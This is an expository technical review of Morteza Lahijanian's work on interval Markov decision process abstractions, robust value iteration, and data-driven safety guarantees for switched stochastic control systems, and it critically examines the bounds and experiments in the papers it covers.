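# Morteza Lahijanian's work on interval Markov decision process abstractions for stochastic and switched systems

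## Guarantees for systems with known dynamics, 2012 to 2020

Morteza Lahijanian is a control engineer on the aerospace faculty of the University of Colorado Boulder. He earned his doctorate at Boston University in 2013 and held research posts at Rice University and Oxford before joining Boulder. The university's page *Morteza Lahijanian* lists "safety and soundness" as his main research theme, with an emphasis on controllers that are correct by construction.

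One line of that work concerns switched stochastic systems. Such a system has a continuous state, such as the temperatures of several rooms, and random noise disturbs that state at every time step. The controller can only choose among finitely many modes (such as one heater on and another off), each with its own dynamics. A switching strategy is a rule that chooses the mode based on what has happened so far. The user supplies a task, often a reach-avoid specification, which asks the system to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. The problem is to find a switching strategy and a number p such that the task succeeds with probability at least p.

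Simulation can estimate the success probability of a given strategy, but it cannot guarantee that probability or find the best strategy on its own. Exact formulas rarely exist. Lahijanian and co-authors instead build an abstraction, a finite model whose states represent regions of the continuous space, so that a success probability computed on the finite model also holds for the real system.

### From a continuous system to intervals

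The method starts from the transition kernel T(q | x, a), the probability that the next state lands in region q when the current state is x and the mode is a. It divides the domain into cells. Each cell becomes one state of the finite model, and each mode becomes one action.

T depends on the exact point x, and a cell contains infinitely many points. So for every starting cell, target cell and mode, the method computes the minimum and maximum of T over all points of the starting cell and uses them as the lower and upper bounds on that transition's probability. One extra state represents everything outside the domain. It is absorbing, meaning that the model never leaves it, so a path that exits the domain counts as a failure even if the real system would have returned.

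The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite decision model in which each transition probability can take any value between a lower and an upper bound, as long as the probabilities out of a state sum to one. Older papers, including Lahijanian's first ones, use the term "bounded-parameter MDP".

A small case shows what the intervals look like. Let the state be a single number on the domain from 0 to 0.8, cut into a left cell [0, 0.4] and a right cell [0.4, 0.8]. In the only mode, the next state is half the current one plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. The right cell then has these transitions:

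| Starting point | to left cell | to right cell | outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0.4 | 0.683 | 0.157 | 0.160 |
| x = 0.8 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.046 |
| Interval for the whole cell | [0.477, 0.683] | [0.157, 0.477] | [0.046, 0.160] |

The extremes happen to fall at the two ends of the cell here. Finding them in general is the expensive part of the method.

### Robust value iteration

An IMDP specifies transition probabilities only as intervals, so it has no single success probability to maximise. The usual approach is to treat the problem as a game. At each step, the strategy picks a mode, and then an imagined opponent, the adversary, picks transition probabilities within the intervals to make success as unlikely as possible.

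Robust value iteration solves this game by repetition. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, write it as follows. Set V₀ to 1 on the goal states and 0 everywhere else. Goal states keep the value 1, and every other state s gets

Vₖ(s) = max over modes a, min over allowed distributions p, of Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

After k rounds, Vₖ(s) is the highest probability of success within k steps from s that a strategy can guarantee against every adversary. If the task has no deadline, the rounds continue until the values converge.

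The inner minimum is a linear program, and calling a solver for every state, mode and round would be slow. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) found a faster method that only requires sorting the successors by value. It first assigns every successor its lower bound. It then distributes the remaining probability in order of value, lowest first, raising each successor to its upper bound before moving to the next.

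Suppose a state has three successors with values 1, 0.5 and 0. The lower bounds on their probabilities add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to assign. The adversary first raises the probability of the successor with value 0 from 0.1 to its upper bound of 0.4. It then gives the other 0.3 to the successor with value 0.5 and leaves the one with value 1 at its lower bound.

| Value of successor | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
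| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Sorting in the opposite order gives the best case. If a second mode at the same state had a worst case of 0.40 and a best case of 0.45, the robust strategy would choose it, even though the first mode might do much better.

The states can be processed independently within each round, so the work suits parallel hardware. On the largest of 35 benchmark models, Mathiesen and colleagues needed 30 seconds with a graphics card. The established model checker PRISM took 1,235 seconds, and Lahijanian's earlier tool took 6,865.

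### Richer tasks, and the step back to the real system

Temporal logic is a formal language for tasks such as "collect a sample, then return to base, and never enter the crater." This is more than a plain reachability task, because arriving at the base counts only once the system has the sample. A standard translation turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which tracks progress by changing state as the system visits labelled regions. The automaton for this example needs four states: no sample yet, sample collected, finished and failed.

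The method then forms the product of the IMDP and the automaton. Each product state pairs a cell with an automaton state. A transition between pairs keeps the interval of the underlying cell transition if the automaton would make the corresponding move, and has probability zero otherwise. Completing the task means reaching any pair marked "finished", and robust value iteration applies unchanged. The product is larger than the original model, and in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, though formulas in practice tend to be short.

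To run the resulting strategy, the controller measures the state, looks up the cell that contains it, updates the automaton and applies the stored mode. The guarantee survives this step because of how the intervals came about. Wherever the true state lies in its cell, the true transition probabilities fall inside the intervals. The real system is therefore one of the adversary's options, and the computation has already allowed for the worst of them. An abstraction with this property is sound. The argument does need the controller to measure the state exactly and the designer to know T exactly. (Work on learned dynamics, from 2020 on, drops the second requirement.)

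The computed guarantee never exceeds the true probability, but it can be well below it, because the adversary may combine transition probabilities that no single state has. In the one-dimensional example, it may combine the highest chance of leaving the domain, 0.160, with the lowest chance of moving left, 0.477, although the first occurs only at x = 0.4 and the second only at x = 0.8. Smaller cells narrow the gap. Later work also narrows it by bounding the probability of reaching whole groups of cells.

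### The 2015 framework

In 2012, Lahijanian, Sean Andersson and Calin Belta abstracted linear systems with bounded noise to an ordinary Markov chain and computed the approximation error separately. They presented the full framework in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2015), where they put the error into the model as intervals and allowed several modes.

The specifications include a probability threshold, such as "reach the destination without hitting an obstacle, with probability at least 0.90". Value iteration gives each cell a lower bound on its success probability, computed against the worst adversary, and an upper bound, computed against the best. Comparing these bounds with the threshold sorts the cells into three classes. A cell with the interval [0.92, 0.97] definitely satisfies the specification, one with [0.30, 0.50] definitely does not, and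 one with [0.85, 0.95] possibly does. In the last case, some points of the cell may satisfy it and others not, or the model may be too coarse for a definite answer.

The refinement algorithm picks the uncertain cell with the widest interval, searches the cells reachable from it, and splits the one whose transition probabilities are least certain. It then recomputes the affected intervals, checks the model again and repeats until every remaining interval is narrower than a limit set by the user. When splitting a cell, the algorithm looks first for pieces from which every possible noise value leads into the same neighbour, because the system then moves there with probability one, leaving no uncertainty in the transition. This requires bounded noise, since under Gaussian noise any outcome has some small chance and no such piece exists.

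Lahijanian and colleagues also considered refining first and checking the model only once at the end. For this approach, they proved that in a single-mode system the gap between the upper and lower success probabilities after k steps is at most ε(N + N² + … + Nᵏ), where ε is the width of the widest transition interval and N is the largest number of successors of any cell. With ten successors and five steps, the factor multiplying ε is 111,110. They concede that using this bound may require far too many splits, and they prefer to check the model after each split.

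Their main synthesis example has three linear modes on a square of side 4, with noise spread uniformly over a smaller square. The task was to maximise the probability of reaching a destination while avoiding obstacles, with a gap of less than 0.05 in every uncertain cell. This took 609 refinements and produced 4,489 states. Abstraction took 114.8 hours, refinement 252.6 and synthesis of the strategy 2.2, a total of more than fifteen days for a problem with two continuous variables.

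The bottleneck was computing the minimum and maximum of the kernel. In a companion example with a single mode, the authors covered each cell with points 0.01 apart and integrated numerically at each point, which they report took most of the time. This sampling also weakens the guarantee slightly, though they do not discuss this at length. The smallest value over the sample points can lie above the true minimum, so although the theory is sound, bounds computed this way are only approximately sound.

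### Exact bounds for linear systems

In *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, Cauchi, Laurenti, Lahijanian and colleagues (2019) used a change of coordinates to remove the sampling for an important class of systems, those whose modes are all linear with Gaussian noise.

In a given mode the next state is Fx + Gw, where w is Gaussian. The noise may be stronger in some directions than in others, and those directions may be tilted relative to the axes. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues of the noise covariance, and V the matrix of its eigenvectors. Multiplying every state by Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ rotates and rescales the space until the noise is independent in each coordinate, with variance 1. The authors lay the grid in these new coordinates, so that each target cell is a box with sides [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The probability of landing in the box then splits into a product of one-dimensional terms,

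T(q | x, a) = ∏ᵢ [Φ(uᵢ − yᵢ) − Φ(lᵢ − yᵢ)],

where y is the expected next state in the new coordinates and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. No numerical integration over a region remains.

The formula has a second useful property. As a function of y it is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function, and so it has no false peaks on which a search could get stuck. Standard convex optimisation finds the maximum. The minimum of a log-concave function over a flat-sided cell always lies at one of the corners. (The theorem in the paper allows for other boundary points too, but log-concavity makes them unnecessary.)

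A drawback of the method is that each mode needs its own grid, because each has its own noise. A rotated grid will not line up with the edges of the goal and the obstacles. To keep the lower bound valid, Cauchi and colleagues count a cell as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal, and as clear of an obstacle only if it lies entirely outside the obstacle.

They compared the method with FAUST², the leading tool of the time, which Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, had described. FAUST² picks one representative point in each cell and uses the transition probabilities from that point as if they held for the whole cell. It accounts for the error separately, from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the kernel can change as the starting point moves. The test system had two variables and one mode, and the question was how likely it was to stay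 inside a square for two steps. These are the results for the C++ versions of both methods:

| Cells | IMDP error | IMDP time (s) | FAUST² error | FAUST² time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 361 | 0.211 | 29 | 1.000 | 137 |
| 1,444 | 0.109 | 511 | 1.000 | 1,202 |
| 2,601 | 0.082 | 2,939 | 0.995 | 3,305 |
| 3,721 | 0.068 | 3,973 | 0.832 | 7,538 |

An error of 1 gives no information, since any two probabilities differ by at most 1. (The authors capped larger values at 1.) The IMDP error is the full distance between the upper and lower bounds, while the FAUST² error is a deviation in either direction from a computed value, so the comparison favors FAUST² if anything. However, it used a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space, and FAUST² also offers local constants, which give tighter errors but take more computing time. I am therefore more confident about which tool has the smaller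 error than about the size of the difference.

The IMDP approach's speed advantage is less certain than its accuracy advantage. *StocHy* (2019) presents a tool that implements both approaches and repeats the comparison on a model of carbon dioxide and temperature in a room. With 2,304 cells, the IMDP error was 0.121, compared with 1 for FAUST², but the IMDP took 1,553 seconds and the new C++ version of FAUST² took 166.

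The difference in accuracy widens with the time horizon. If the one-step error of FAUST² is E, the error over N steps is E times N, because the calculation assumes the worst possible discrepancy at every step and adds these errors together. The total can exceed 1. An IMDP includes the uncertainty in its transition probabilities. The adversary must choose a proper distribution at each step, and a path that has reached the goal or left the domain adds no further uncertainty. The lower and upper bounds are both probabilities, so the gap between them cannot exceed 1. The gap can grow for a while, as the 2015 bound allows, but it need not keep growing. In a two-mode reach-avoid example with 3,612 states, Cauchi and colleagues found that the largest gap levelled off as the horizon lengthened.

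That example had no deadline, which FAUST² could not handle. Value iteration does not always reach its final values in finitely many rounds, although both the 2015 and the 2019 paper state that it does. For example, a state that moves to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never reaches 1. A lower bound is still valid if the iteration stops early, because each round gives the probability of success within that many steps. An upper bound computed the same way may be too low. *IMPaCT* (2024), which introduces a competing tool, criticises StocHy on these grounds. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adopts one remedy, which is to iterate a lower and an upper value together and track the gap between them as it narrows.

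### More than ten dimensions

In the 2019 paper, Cauchi and colleagues report checking a system with eleven continuous variables using 8,190 states. The run took 25,500 seconds, about seven hours, and the reported error was 0.003. But the system had a single mode, so there was no strategy to find, and the grid was coarse, with cells of side 1 on a domain of side 2.

The error figure is hard to reconcile with the system they describe. Each variable is multiplied by −0.95 at every step, receives noise of standard deviation 0.1 (taking w to have unit variance), and must stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. For the two-variable version, they report an error of 0.030. A trajectory that starts at the corner (1, 1) has a probability of only 0.48 of staying in range for the first step. One that starts at the origin stays in range for all 50 steps with a probability above 0.9. Both points belong to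 the same cell, so any valid interval for that cell must be at least 0.4 wide. Either the noise was much smaller than 0.1 or the error column measures something else.

*StocHy* reports a twelve-variable example with 8,190 states, which took 21,134 seconds and had an error of about 0.00000005. It attributes the small error partly to dynamics that pull the state toward the centre. But the task was to stay in the box forever, which has probability zero from every starting point under Gaussian noise, so the tight bounds are little evidence of precision. Both studies show that software can build and solve a coarse IMDP in eleven or twelve dimensions within hours, but not that the guarantees at that scale are tight enough to use. Finer grids quickly require much more computation, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

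Laurenti, Lahijanian and colleagues extended the method to continuous-time systems in *Formal and Efficient Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Stochastic Hybrid Processes* (2020). They widened the intervals to account for paths that leave the safe set and return between sampling instants. They also found that, for a given cell size, the shortest time step is not always best, because less noise accumulates over a short step and the cells are then too coarse relative to that noise.

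## Learning unknown dynamics from data, from 2020

All of these methods need the exact transition kernel. In *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems*, Jackson, Frew, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2021) argue that it is often unavailable for modern systems, because engineers increasingly build AI modules into them as black boxes. A guarantee then covers only the model, and they ask how to extend it to the system itself. The same four had already given a practical motive in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), where they wrote that without assurances, self-driving cars, medical robots and autonomous aircraft would stay confined to narrow domains.

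They learn the unknown dynamics from data, bound the learning error, and widen the IMDP's intervals to cover it. The 2020 method only checks whether a system stays safe. To their knowledge, it was the first abstraction-based verification method that did not assume known dynamics. The 2021 method also finds a switching strategy.

### Learning with an error bound

In the 2021 setting, the next state in mode u is

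x′ = f_u(x) + g_u(x) + v,

where f_u is known, g_u is unknown and v is noise with a known distribution. For example, f_u could be a linear approximation of the system and g_u everything the approximation leaves out. Each data point records a state, a mode and the state that followed. Subtracting f_u(x) from the observed next state leaves a noisy sample of g_u(x).

Gaussian process regression turns these samples into an estimate of the function together with a measure of uncertainty at each point. The user first picks a kernel κ(x, x′), which expresses how closely the function's values at two points should be related. The usual choice, the squared exponential, falls off smoothly with distance. Let Y be the observed values, K the matrix of κ between all pairs of samples, and k(x) the vector of κ between x and each sample. The estimate μ and the uncertainty σ are then

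μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹Y,

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The constant λ stops the estimate from following the noise too closely. The uncertainty is small near the samples and grows away from them.

In the textbook version, σ(x) is a true standard deviation because the method assumes that a Gaussian process generated the function and that the noise is Gaussian. Jackson and colleagues assume neither. They require g_u to lie in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from weighted sums of copies of κ centred at different points, and its norm there to be at most a known number B. The norm measures complexity and is large for a function that swings sharply over a short distance. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a finite dataset cannot rule out a spike between two samples.

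Under that assumption, a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan gives |μ(x) − g(x)| < βσ(x) at every point of the domain at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. As Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, state it,

β = B + θ√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where θ is the noise level and γ, the information gain, measures how much the samples could reveal about the function.

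The papers from 2020 to 2022 give a different β, with the whole expression multiplied by θ/√λ, where λ is only slightly above 1. This cannot be right, because the bound would then shrink to zero as the noise did, making the estimate perfect everywhere after a single sample. At the noise level of 0.01 used in the 2021 experiments, the printed β is about a hundred times too small. If the software used the formula as printed, the experiments used much tighter error bounds than the theorem justifies.

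### From the error bound to intervals

To bound a transition probability, the method first computes the starting cell's image under the learned dynamics, which is where its points would land if the estimate were perfect and there were no noise. For the lower bound, the method shrinks the target cell on every side by ε + η, where ε is a margin for learning error and η a margin for noise. If the image fits inside the shrunken cell, every starting point reaches the target as long as the learning error and the noise stay within their margins. For the upper bound, the method enlarges the target by the same amount. If the image misses the enlarged cell, the system can land in the target only when the learning error or the noise exceeds its margin.

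In a hypothetical two-dimensional example, a target cell has side 0.125, the noise never exceeds 0.01, and the learning error in each component stays below 0.02 with probability 0.99, independently of the other.

| Image of the starting cell | Transition interval |
| --- | --- |
| Inside the shrunken cell (side 0.065) | [0.9801, 1] |
| Entirely outside the enlarged cell (side 0.185) | [0, 0.0199] |
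| Anything else | [0, 1] |

The last row is a real weakness, since an image that straddles the border between two cells gives no information about either.

A small margin ε leaves more room for the image but holds with lower probability. In one of the 2020 examples, reducing ε from 0.12 eventually removed the safety guarantee almost everywhere. In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (2022), Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues choose ε separately for each pair of cells, based on the distance between the edge of the image and the edge of the target.

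The upper bound in the 2021 paper contains another mistake. The 0.0199 in the table is 1 − 0.99², the chance that at least one component exceeds its margin. Equation (9) instead multiplies the two individual chances, giving 0.0001, the chance that both do. The noise term has the same error. The 2020 and 2022 papers have the correct form, so this looks like an isolated slip. An upper bound that is too low restricts the adversary's choices, which can make the computed success probability too high. The effect is limited because the upper bound on leaving the domain comes from the lower-bound formula, which is correct, so the adversary can still put some of the missing probability on failure.

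Once the intervals are computed, the method builds the product with the automaton and runs robust value iteration as before. The tasks are specified in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which describes behavior completed in finite time.

The 2021 paper adds a bound on how much worse the robust strategy can be than the best possible one. Jackson and colleagues solve the IMDP a second time, choosing both the strategy and the adversary to maximize the probability of success, and subtract the robust guarantee from the result. They consider all strategies because another one might do better than the robust strategy's best case. In the earlier example of a choice between two modes, the robust strategy guaranteed 0.40 and the other mode could reach at most 0.70, so the loss is at most 0.30.

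### The experiments

The 2021 experiments use a square of side 4, cut into 1,024 cells, and a probability threshold of 0.95. One test uses a slightly changed version of the three-mode linear example from 2015, but treats all the dynamics as unknown and learns them from 200 samples per mode. The authors report that the map of successful starting cells closely resembles the one computed from full knowledge of the dynamics. But the noise was much smaller than in 2015, never exceeding 0.01, which is less than a tenth of a cell's width. The system was therefore nearly deterministic, so the result provides little evidence of how well the learning works with substantial noise.

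The other system has four nonlinear modes, with 300 samples for each. Each mode pushes the state about half a unit in one direction, with sine and cosine terms bending the path. In the hardest task, the system had to visit two regions and avoid obstacles. One simulated path ran into an obstacle, and the rest succeeded. Two of the starting points were in cells classed as only "possibly" meeting the threshold, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the failed path began in one of them. Either way, one failure is compatible with a guaranteed success probability of 0.95, though a handful of simulations could not confirm that guarantee. The strategy was provably close to optimal from many states, but from a significant number of others the bound on its loss was 1, which is uninformative. Jackson and colleagues suggest using a map of these bounds to decide where to collect more data or use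 smaller cells.

The 2022 experiments show the effect of data more directly, because they include a baseline with known dynamics. In a linear example, the undetermined region shrank towards the baseline as the dataset grew from 100 to 500 to 2,000 samples, though the shrinkage slowed. Jackson and colleagues also verified a two-dimensional nonlinear system with 16,384 cells and 2,000 samples, which took 91.2 hours. Most of that time was spent computing the cells' images and error bounds. More data can loosen these bounds unless the search for the extremes goes deeper, because each bound is a sum with one term per sample.

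### Confidence in the data and chance at each step

A deeper problem with putting learning error into the transition intervals is that they combine it with noise, and value iteration treats both as if they were redrawn at every step. The system does draw new noise at each step, but the δ in the error bound concerns the dataset. If an unlucky dataset gives a misleading estimate, that estimate stays wrong at every step.

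Suppose a mode takes the system to the goal with probability at least 0.99 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Value iteration gives 0.99 after one step, 0.9999 after two, and 1 in the limit. This is correct if the remaining 0.01 comes from noise, because the system can try again. But trying again does not help if the 0.01 comes from the data. In that case, one can conclude with only 99% confidence in the dataset that the system reaches the goal, and the limit of 1 omits that confidence level.

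Mixing can also make the result too pessimistic. If the calculation assigns a 0.01 probability of failure to each step, the probability of staying safe for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the 0.01 is all learning error, the correct conclusion is that, with 99% confidence, the system is certain to stay safe.

So the number from the 2021 method is neither a success probability for the dataset at hand nor a confidence level. The method's correctness theorem also does not hold in the sense of the earlier work, where the true transition probabilities always lay inside the intervals. The same problem is clearest in the 2022 paper, whose system has noise in the measurements but none in the dynamics. Every true transition therefore has probability 0 or 1, and an interval such as [0, 0.02] can only reflect uncertainty about the data.

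Some later work separates the probability of success from the confidence in what was learned from data. In their 2024 paper on error bounds, Reed and colleagues report a safety probability of 99.9% over ten steps, with 95% confidence in the learned model. Other groups include both probabilities in the problem statement. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) requires one probability that the strategy succeeds and another that the dataset leads to a valid answer. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for the same kind of problem, also uses both and describes the second as unavoidable with any finite sample.

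### Can anyone know the kernel's constants?

The error bound requires valid values for B and γ. Both depend on the kernel, and B also depends on the unknown function. If B is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The 2022 paper notes that many users choose these constants by rules of thumb, and it provides formulas to use instead.

The formula for γ bounds the information gain by m ln(1 + s/λ), where m is the number of samples and s is the largest value of κ(x, x). With 200 samples, s = 1, δ = 0.01 and a noise level of 0.01, the term containing γ adds only about 0.17 to β. Reed and colleagues set B to 10 in a two-dimensional linear example, so B affects β far more.

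Jackson and colleagues propose bounding B by the largest absolute value of the function divided by the square root of the kernel's smallest value on the domain. This bound is not valid in general. For example, let a and b be two nearby points with κ(a, b) = 0.99 and κ(a, a) = κ(b, b) = 1, and let f(x) = 100κ(x, a) − 100κ(x, b). On the segment between them, f falls from 1 to −1, so the formula gives 1/√0.99, about 1.005, but the true norm is √200, about 14.1. The proof fails because it compares two matrices entry by entry but needs their difference to be positive semidefinite, which is a stronger condition. The formula also requires a bound on the unknown function's values, which Jackson and colleagues suggest deriving from its Lipschitz constant. Reed and colleagues still cite this result in 2024 as a formal way to bound B.

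The RKHS assumption is also stricter than it may look. With a squared exponential kernel, the space contains no nonzero linear function on a square, so the linear test systems have no finite B. The authors point out that functions in the space can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. One could therefore replace the function with an approximation and add the approximation error to the bound, but the papers do not do this.

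The main alternative is to assume a Lipschitz constant directly, as *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* does. An engineer may find such a constant easier to judge than an RKHS norm. However, *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) argues that a Lipschitz constant is hard to certify from finite data, and that using a single one for the whole domain makes the results conservative.

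### Neural networks and deep kernels

Gaussian processes also scale badly, because the computation needed for regression grows with the cube of the number of samples, and systems with more variables need many more samples. Neural networks handle large datasets better, and in 2022 Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti published a synthesis method for systems whose dynamics are given as a neural network. However, its guarantee applies to the network, and Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian wrote in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) that bounding the difference between a network and the system it imitates was still an open problem.

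Deep kernel learning combines neural networks with Gaussian processes. A neural network transforms the inputs, and an ordinary kernel then compares the transformed points. The network can train on all the data, while the Gaussian process predicts from a small subset. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as a way to scale the earlier method and represent more complex systems.

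Reed and colleagues tested the method on a car model with three variables and seven modes. The largest prediction error over 100,000 test points fell from 1.85 with a plain Gaussian process to 0.086. Part of the gain came from extra data, because the network used 10,000 samples per mode and the plain process only 400. When the network used the same 400 samples, the error was 0.17. The first abstraction took 434 minutes instead of 4,876, and after two refinements 13% of the space was undetermined, compared with 20%. They also tested the method on a car model with five variables. The strategy met the 0.95 threshold from 44% of the space, and 39% remained undetermined.

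The guarantee in this version assumes instead that a Gaussian process with the learned kernel generated the dynamics. The method adds the model's uncertainty to the variance of the noise, so it also treats learning error as new random noise at each step. The learned kernel can be overconfident. In one mode of the two-dimensional system, only 21% of true values fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, when about 95% should have. Adding a network layer or changing the training settings fixed this, but the problem was visible because the true dynamics were known. A user would have to check for it on held-out data, since computing the guarantee does not detect it.

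The 2024 paper returns to the RKHS assumption and derives tighter error bounds for noise with a known bound. It splits the error into the part that would remain without noise and the part that noise adds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded random terms strays from its mean, bounds the second part. The new error bound does not require γ and allows a much smaller λ, which reduces σ(x). The table gives average bounds at 95% confidence, summed over the components of the state.

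| System and kernel | Actual error | New bound | 2017 bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 variables, linear, plain kernel | 0.07 | 0.50 | 7.53 |
| 2 variables, linear, deep kernel | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3.66 |
| 5-variable car, plain kernel | 0.68 | 6.16 | 22.63 |
| 5-variable car, deep kernel | 0.06 | 0.40 | 6.82 |

The last column gives the correct form of the Chowdhury and Gopalan bound, without the extra factor. An average error of 7.53 would be useless on the 2021 domain, which is 4 units wide. Reed and colleagues also report that safety guarantees based on that bound fell to zero after three steps in both of their control examples. This makes me doubt the 2021 results, though it does not prove that they depend on the misprinted formula, because the sample sizes and kernels differ. The newer bounds are much tighter and might well restore similar results.

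As stated, the new bound holds with 95% confidence at each point separately, whereas the 2017 theorem covers all points at once. A safety guarantee requires the error to stay within its limit throughout every cell, and the chance that the bound fails somewhere can exceed 5%. The margins in the table suggest this would rarely cause trouble in practice. The paper also gives a version that holds everywhere with certainty if B is valid. For a pendulum, this version guarantees safety for one step with probability 0.923, compared with 0.999 for the 95% version.

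Later in 2024, *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian) returned to black-box AI components, with a shield for controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. The shield replaces the neural controller's action only if that action is not among those that keep the risk of a safety violation below a set limit. Reed and Lahijanian learn the dynamics with a deep kernel, build an IMDP and remove the unsafe actions from it. They tested the method on systems that included a spacecraft with six variables. The noise must be bounded, because the safety requirements have no deadline. As before, the transition intervals include the learning error, so confidence in the data is confused with chance at each step.

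## Guarding against an unknown noise distribution, from 2022

The Gaussian process methods learn unknown dynamics but still require either the full noise distribution or a hard limit on the size of the noise. In practice, engineers estimate the distribution from measurements, and it may change afterward.

A modest error in the assumed noise distribution can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a controller returns the state to the centre of a band at every step, and Gaussian noise then displaces it. If the band extends three standard deviations to either side of the centre, the state stays inside for 100 steps with probability 0.76. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than assumed, the probability falls to 0.19.

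Gracia, Boskos and colleagues posted a method for this problem online in 2022. Lahijanian did not co-write the conference version, *Distributionally Robust Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems* (2023), but he did co-write the longer journal version, *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2025).

### A ball of distributions

The next state in mode u is f_u(x) + v, where f_u is known and v is noise. The user supplies a nominal noise distribution and a radius ε, and assumes that the true distribution lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the nominal one.

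The s-Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving an amount m over a distance d adds m·dˢ to a total, and the s-Wasserstein distance is the s-th root of the smallest possible total. The 2023 and 2025 case studies use s = 2, so a move twice as long counts four times as much.

The Wasserstein distance works well when the nominal distribution comes from data. That distribution might consist of ten recorded noise values, each with probability 0.1, while the true distribution may be smooth and give those exact values probability zero. By a measure that compares probabilities point by point, the two would be completely different. Their Wasserstein distance is still small if probability only has to move a short way to turn one into the other.

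Gracia and colleagues build the finite model in two steps. They first treat the nominal distribution as correct and construct an ordinary IMDP, whose intervals cover the range of transition probabilities across the points in each cell. They then let the adversary choose any distribution that those intervals allow and move probability between cells. Each amount moved is multiplied by the s-th power of the distance between the two cells' closest points, and the sum of these products can be at most εˢ.

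The outcomes of these two steps form an ambiguity set, the set of distributions that the strategy must guard against. A model with an arbitrary ambiguity set for each state and action is a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP). An IMDP is the special case in which intervals define the set.

The abstraction is sound because the noise is additive. From a point x, the next state is f_u(x) plus the noise, and shifting two distributions by the same amount doesn't change the distance between them. Grouping points into cells can't increase this distance, because the method measures between the closest points of the cells. The true transition probabilities therefore stay within the distance the adversary is allowed.

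As a small example, let s = 1 and ε = 0.02, and suppose the noise can carry the state into only three cells. The "good" cell has value 1, the "middle" cell 0.5 and the "unsafe" cell 0. They lie along a line in that order, with a gap of 0.1 between good and middle and 0.2 between middle and unsafe. The middle cell is 0.1 wide, so good and unsafe are 0.4 apart.

| Next cell | Nominal interval | Worst nominal choice | After transport | Worst case with plain intervals |
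| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good (value 1) | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle (0.5) | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe (0) | [0, 0.1] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The adversary's best option is to move probability from good to middle, which lowers the expected value by 0.5 for every 0.1 of cost, twice as much as either of the other two moves. With a budget of 0.02, it can move 0.2 of the probability this way, lowering the expected value from 0.80 to 0.70.

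The last column shows the result of computing a separate interval for each cell over the whole ball instead. Lowering the good cell to 0.5 uses the entire budget, and so does raising the unsafe cell to 0.2. Separate intervals let the adversary do both at once, which uses twice the budget, and with many cells it can exceed the budget many times over.

The robust MDP adds some conservatism of its own. In an ordinary grid, neighbouring cells touch, so the distance between them is zero and moving probability from one to the other uses none of the radius. The method must allow this for any positive radius, because the probability in a cell might lie right at its edge. Removing all of the added conservatism therefore requires shrinking the cells as well as the radius.

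### Solving the adversary's problem

For a fixed cell and mode, the adversary chooses a nominal distribution within the intervals, a transport plan and the resulting final distribution. The constraints and the expected value it minimises are all linear, so this is a linear program. A transport plan has a variable for every pair of cells, so the number of variables grows with the square of the number of cells, whereas an IMDP requires only one variable per cell.

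Linear programming duality replaces the budget with a price μ per unit of transport cost. Let V be the current value of each cell and c the cost of moving between two cells. If the adversary pays this price, the lowest combined cost it can achieve for probability that starts in cell j is

hⱼ(μ) = minᵢ { V(qᵢ) + μ c(qᵢ, qⱼ) }.

The original problem then has the same answer as

max over μ ≥ 0 of [ min over nominal γ̂ of Σⱼ γ̂ⱼ hⱼ(μ) − μεˢ ].

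For a fixed μ, the inner minimum is the ordinary IMDP problem with hⱼ in place of the cell values. The 2025 paper solves it by adding one variable, which needs only one candidate value tried per reachable cell. The outer function is concave in μ, so a one-dimensional search finds its maximum.

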